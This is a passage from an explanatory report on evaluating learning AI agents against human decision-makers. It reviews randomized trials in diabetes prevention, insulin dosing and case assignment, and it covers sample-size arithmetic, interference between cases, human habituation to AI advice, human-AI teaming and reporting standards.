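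In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) compared a learning agent with human coaches by randomly referring 368 adults at risk of diabetes to a phone app or a yearlong program led by people. According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the app sends a message, checks whether the user acts on it, and adapts later messages to the response.

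After a year, 58 of 183 people referred to the app (31.7%) and 59 of 185 referred to coaches (31.9%) had met a target based on weight, exercise and blood sugar. The app's excess regret was about 0.2 successes per 100 people. The trial was designed to show *noninferiority*, meaning that the app was not worse by more than a chosen margin. At the one-sided 95% confidence limit, the app was 8.2 percentage points worse, within the margin of 15. That margin is generous, since it would have included an app that helped only 17 people in 100, about half as many as the coaches.

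Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that 63.9% of the app group completed the program, compared with 50.3% of the coached group. The result can help a doctor decide where to refer patients, because ease of access is part of what the app offers. It doesn't show whether the app or a coach gives better advice at each step. A later review of 11 studies, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, found no other randomized trial of such a program.

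Two insulin trials come closer to comparing individual decisions. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. Blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with the physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the AI was noninferior by the trial's margin of 6 points. Physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations but adopted 752 of 760, so the AI group's results were nearly those of the AI alone.

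Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, studied 84 adults who injected insulin at home. For one group, an algorithm recommended weekly changes to insulin settings based on each patient's recent results. In the other group, patients or their physicians decided when to make changes. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the algorithm (0.05 to 0.75). But the algorithm made 504 recommendations and the other group made only 65 changes, so the benefit may have come from more frequent attention rather than better judgment about each dose.

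People did better than an algorithm in a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave legal analysts case lists chosen by managers or by an algorithm. Analysts completed about 40% of cases on time when managers chose the list, and about 5 percentage points fewer when the algorithm did. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, using knowledge that the algorithm's data lacked. That knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the algorithm didn't learn and it evened out workloads.

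### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose doctors cure 54% of patients and an agent cures 60%. The usual approximation for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two cure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × (0.2484 + 0.24) / 0.0036, or about 1,064 patients per group. Telling 57% from 60% takes about 4,226 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

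The trial can be much smaller if the agent and the doctors usually agree. Suppose they agree on 80% of patients, and in the other 20% the agent's choice cures 65% and the doctor's cures 35%. The overall difference is still 6 points. If both record their choices and a coin flip picks between them only when they differ, 40 patients per group are enough. Finding those 80 patients takes about 400 in total, instead of the 2,128 in the ordinary trial. But the doctors have to state a choice for every patient, and may take less care if it might not be used.

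A trial large enough to compare averages may be too small to detect rare disasters. If none of the agent's 1,064 patients suffers one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 1 in 355.

### When the agent learns during the trial

The sample-size formula assumes that the agent's cure rate is fixed and that patients' results are independent. Neither is true if the agent uses what it learns from one patient to treat the next. A trial with one agent is then a single run, however many patients it includes, and would probably not reveal rare runs with very high regret, such as those of the clinic that tests two treatments and commits to one. Evaluators can run separate copies of the agent at several hospitals and treat each hospital as one observation.

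Splitting cases between the agent and the person also slows the agent's learning. In the earlier example, the agent needed 1,111 decisions before it decided better than the person. If it receives half the cases and learns only from those, it reaches that point after about 2,222 cases in total. Evaluators should therefore plot results over time and state how many cases the agent learned from.

In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) found that a learning agent's advantage over a fixed rule depended on when it was measured. They randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to receive either no messages or exercise messages chosen by the agent, by a fixed rule based on behavioral science, or at random. In the first month, the agent's group increased its daily steps by 238 more than the fixed-rule group did. In the second month, the difference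 was 135 steps and no longer statistically significant.

The researchers warn that some of their calculations may overstate how certain the agent's results are, because it learned from all its users' data together. They also analyzed only 7,711 users, partly because many others withdrew or had too little step data, so the groups they compared may differ in ways that the original random assignment would have prevented.

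Random choice is a useful baseline in trials too. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* describes a trial in which a learning agent that chose text messages didn't improve mental health overall compared with choosing them at random.

### When people learn from the agent

People also change during a trial. They may start to follow advice without thinking, ignore it after too many false alarms, or learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which we can illustrate with doctors' cure rates after several months:

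| Doctor's experience | Cure rate now |
|---|---|
| Never had advice | 60% |
| Gets advice for the first time | 66% |
| Has had advice throughout | 63% |
| Had advice until now, then lost it | 57% |

The *immediate effect* of advice is 6 points. The *habituation effect* is −3 points, because doctors used to the advice do worse with it than doctors new to it. The *global effect* of having advice throughout, compared with never having it, is therefore 3 points. The *skilling effect* is also −3 points, because doctors who lose the advice do worse than those who never had it.

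Randomizing each case separately can give the wrong estimate of the global effect here. Every doctor then gets advice on about half of their cases. If this causes half of the changes above, doctors cure 64.5% of patients when they get advice and 58.5% when they don't. The trial shows a benefit of 6 points, twice the global effect, partly because getting advice on some cases has made doctors worse at treating the others without it.

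Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some doctors to always have advice, some to never have it, and others to start or stop having it at different times. This design separates the four effects but needs many doctors. The judge study randomized individual cases, so advice in one case could have affected decisions in later ones. An earlier analysis found no sign of this, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

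People can also learn something useful from an agent. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026) used reinforcement learning to find short tips for players managing a virtual kitchen. The tips improved players' results, and players combined them with their own experience to find further strategies. If doctors in a comparison group pick up an agent's methods, the agent's measured advantage shrinks even though the agent has helped both groups.

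### When cases affect one another

Suppose a hospital has 10 intensive-care beds, and a coin flip assigns each patient to the agent or a doctor. If the agent fills 8 beds, its patients may do better because the doctor's patients have only 2 left. That advantage would disappear if the agent handled everyone, because there would still be only 10 beds.

The hospital could instead run a *switchback experiment*, in which the agent handles all patients in some weeks and doctors handle them in others, in random order. Patients admitted in one week may still occupy beds in the next, so the evaluator may need to leave a gap after each switch or use longer periods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists switchback experiments and silent tests among the parts of running learning systems in production.

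Switching usually requires more cases, because patients treated in the same week share staff, infections and other conditions. Suppose 50 patients arrive each week and outcomes within a week have a correlation of 0.02. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so each side needs about 2,107 patients (about 42 weeks of arrivals) instead of 1,064.

### Scoring the person and agent as a team

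If people will always make the final decision, the evaluator should compare the person and agent working together with each working alone, using the same comparator for all three. In the earlier example, the doctor would cure 600 of 1,000 patients and the agent 640. If the two together would cure 650, and the best rule using their combined information would cure 700, the team's regret is 50, compared with 100 for the doctor and 60 for the agent.

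*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a person could learn to use an AI's advice. Before each yes-or-no decision, the person has some confidence that the answer is yes, and then sees the AI's confidence. The paper measures regret against the best action for each pair of confidence levels, which it treats as the context.

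With 4 levels of human confidence and 10 levels of AI confidence, there are 40 combinations to learn about. Ignoring constants, worst-case regret over T decisions provably grows at least as fast as √(4 × 10 × T), which is about 632 for 10,000 decisions.

Learning is easier if a yes never becomes less likely as the person's or the AI's confidence rises, a condition called *perfect alignment*. The person then needs only one cutoff for each level of their own confidence, and says yes when the AI's confidence is above it. If the person uses only a few levels, regret can be as low as √(T ln T), or about 303, however many levels the AI uses.

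On data from two experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, a learning algorithm that used cutoffs had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately. The exception was a task about people's incomes, where the chance of a yes didn't rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The learner was an algorithm, so the results don't show that people would learn as quickly. The theory also assumes that the right answer eventually becomes known whatever the person decides, which isn't true for bail or loans.

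A person and an agent working together can outperform either one alone. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an agent ruled out some actions in a wildfire game and left the final choice to the player. In a study of 1,600 participants, players with this help did about 30% better than players alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. Most of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from the agent, but the players' choices also helped.

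### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a comparison between an agent and people, using the diabetes-prevention trial as an example.

| Item | What to state | Diabetes-prevention trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Who or what the agent's score is measured against | Four remote programs led by human coaches |
| Information available to each side | What the agent and the people knew when they decided | The app tracked activity, weight, location and calendar; coaches led group programs |
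| Horizon | How long the comparison lasted and whether the agent was learning | 12 months, with the app adapting throughout |
| Estimator | How the researchers calculated the difference, including any missing outcomes | Share of each referred group that met the target |
| Overlap | Which cases could have gone to either side, with the effective sample size if the data come from a log | Every participant had an equal chance of either referral |
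| Uncertainty | The interval around the difference, and whether cases or runs were independent | −0.2 points, with a one-sided lower limit of −8.2 |
| Worst outcomes | The number and size of serious failures on each side | The main score counts reaching a diabetic blood-sugar level the same as failing to improve, so readers need separate figures |
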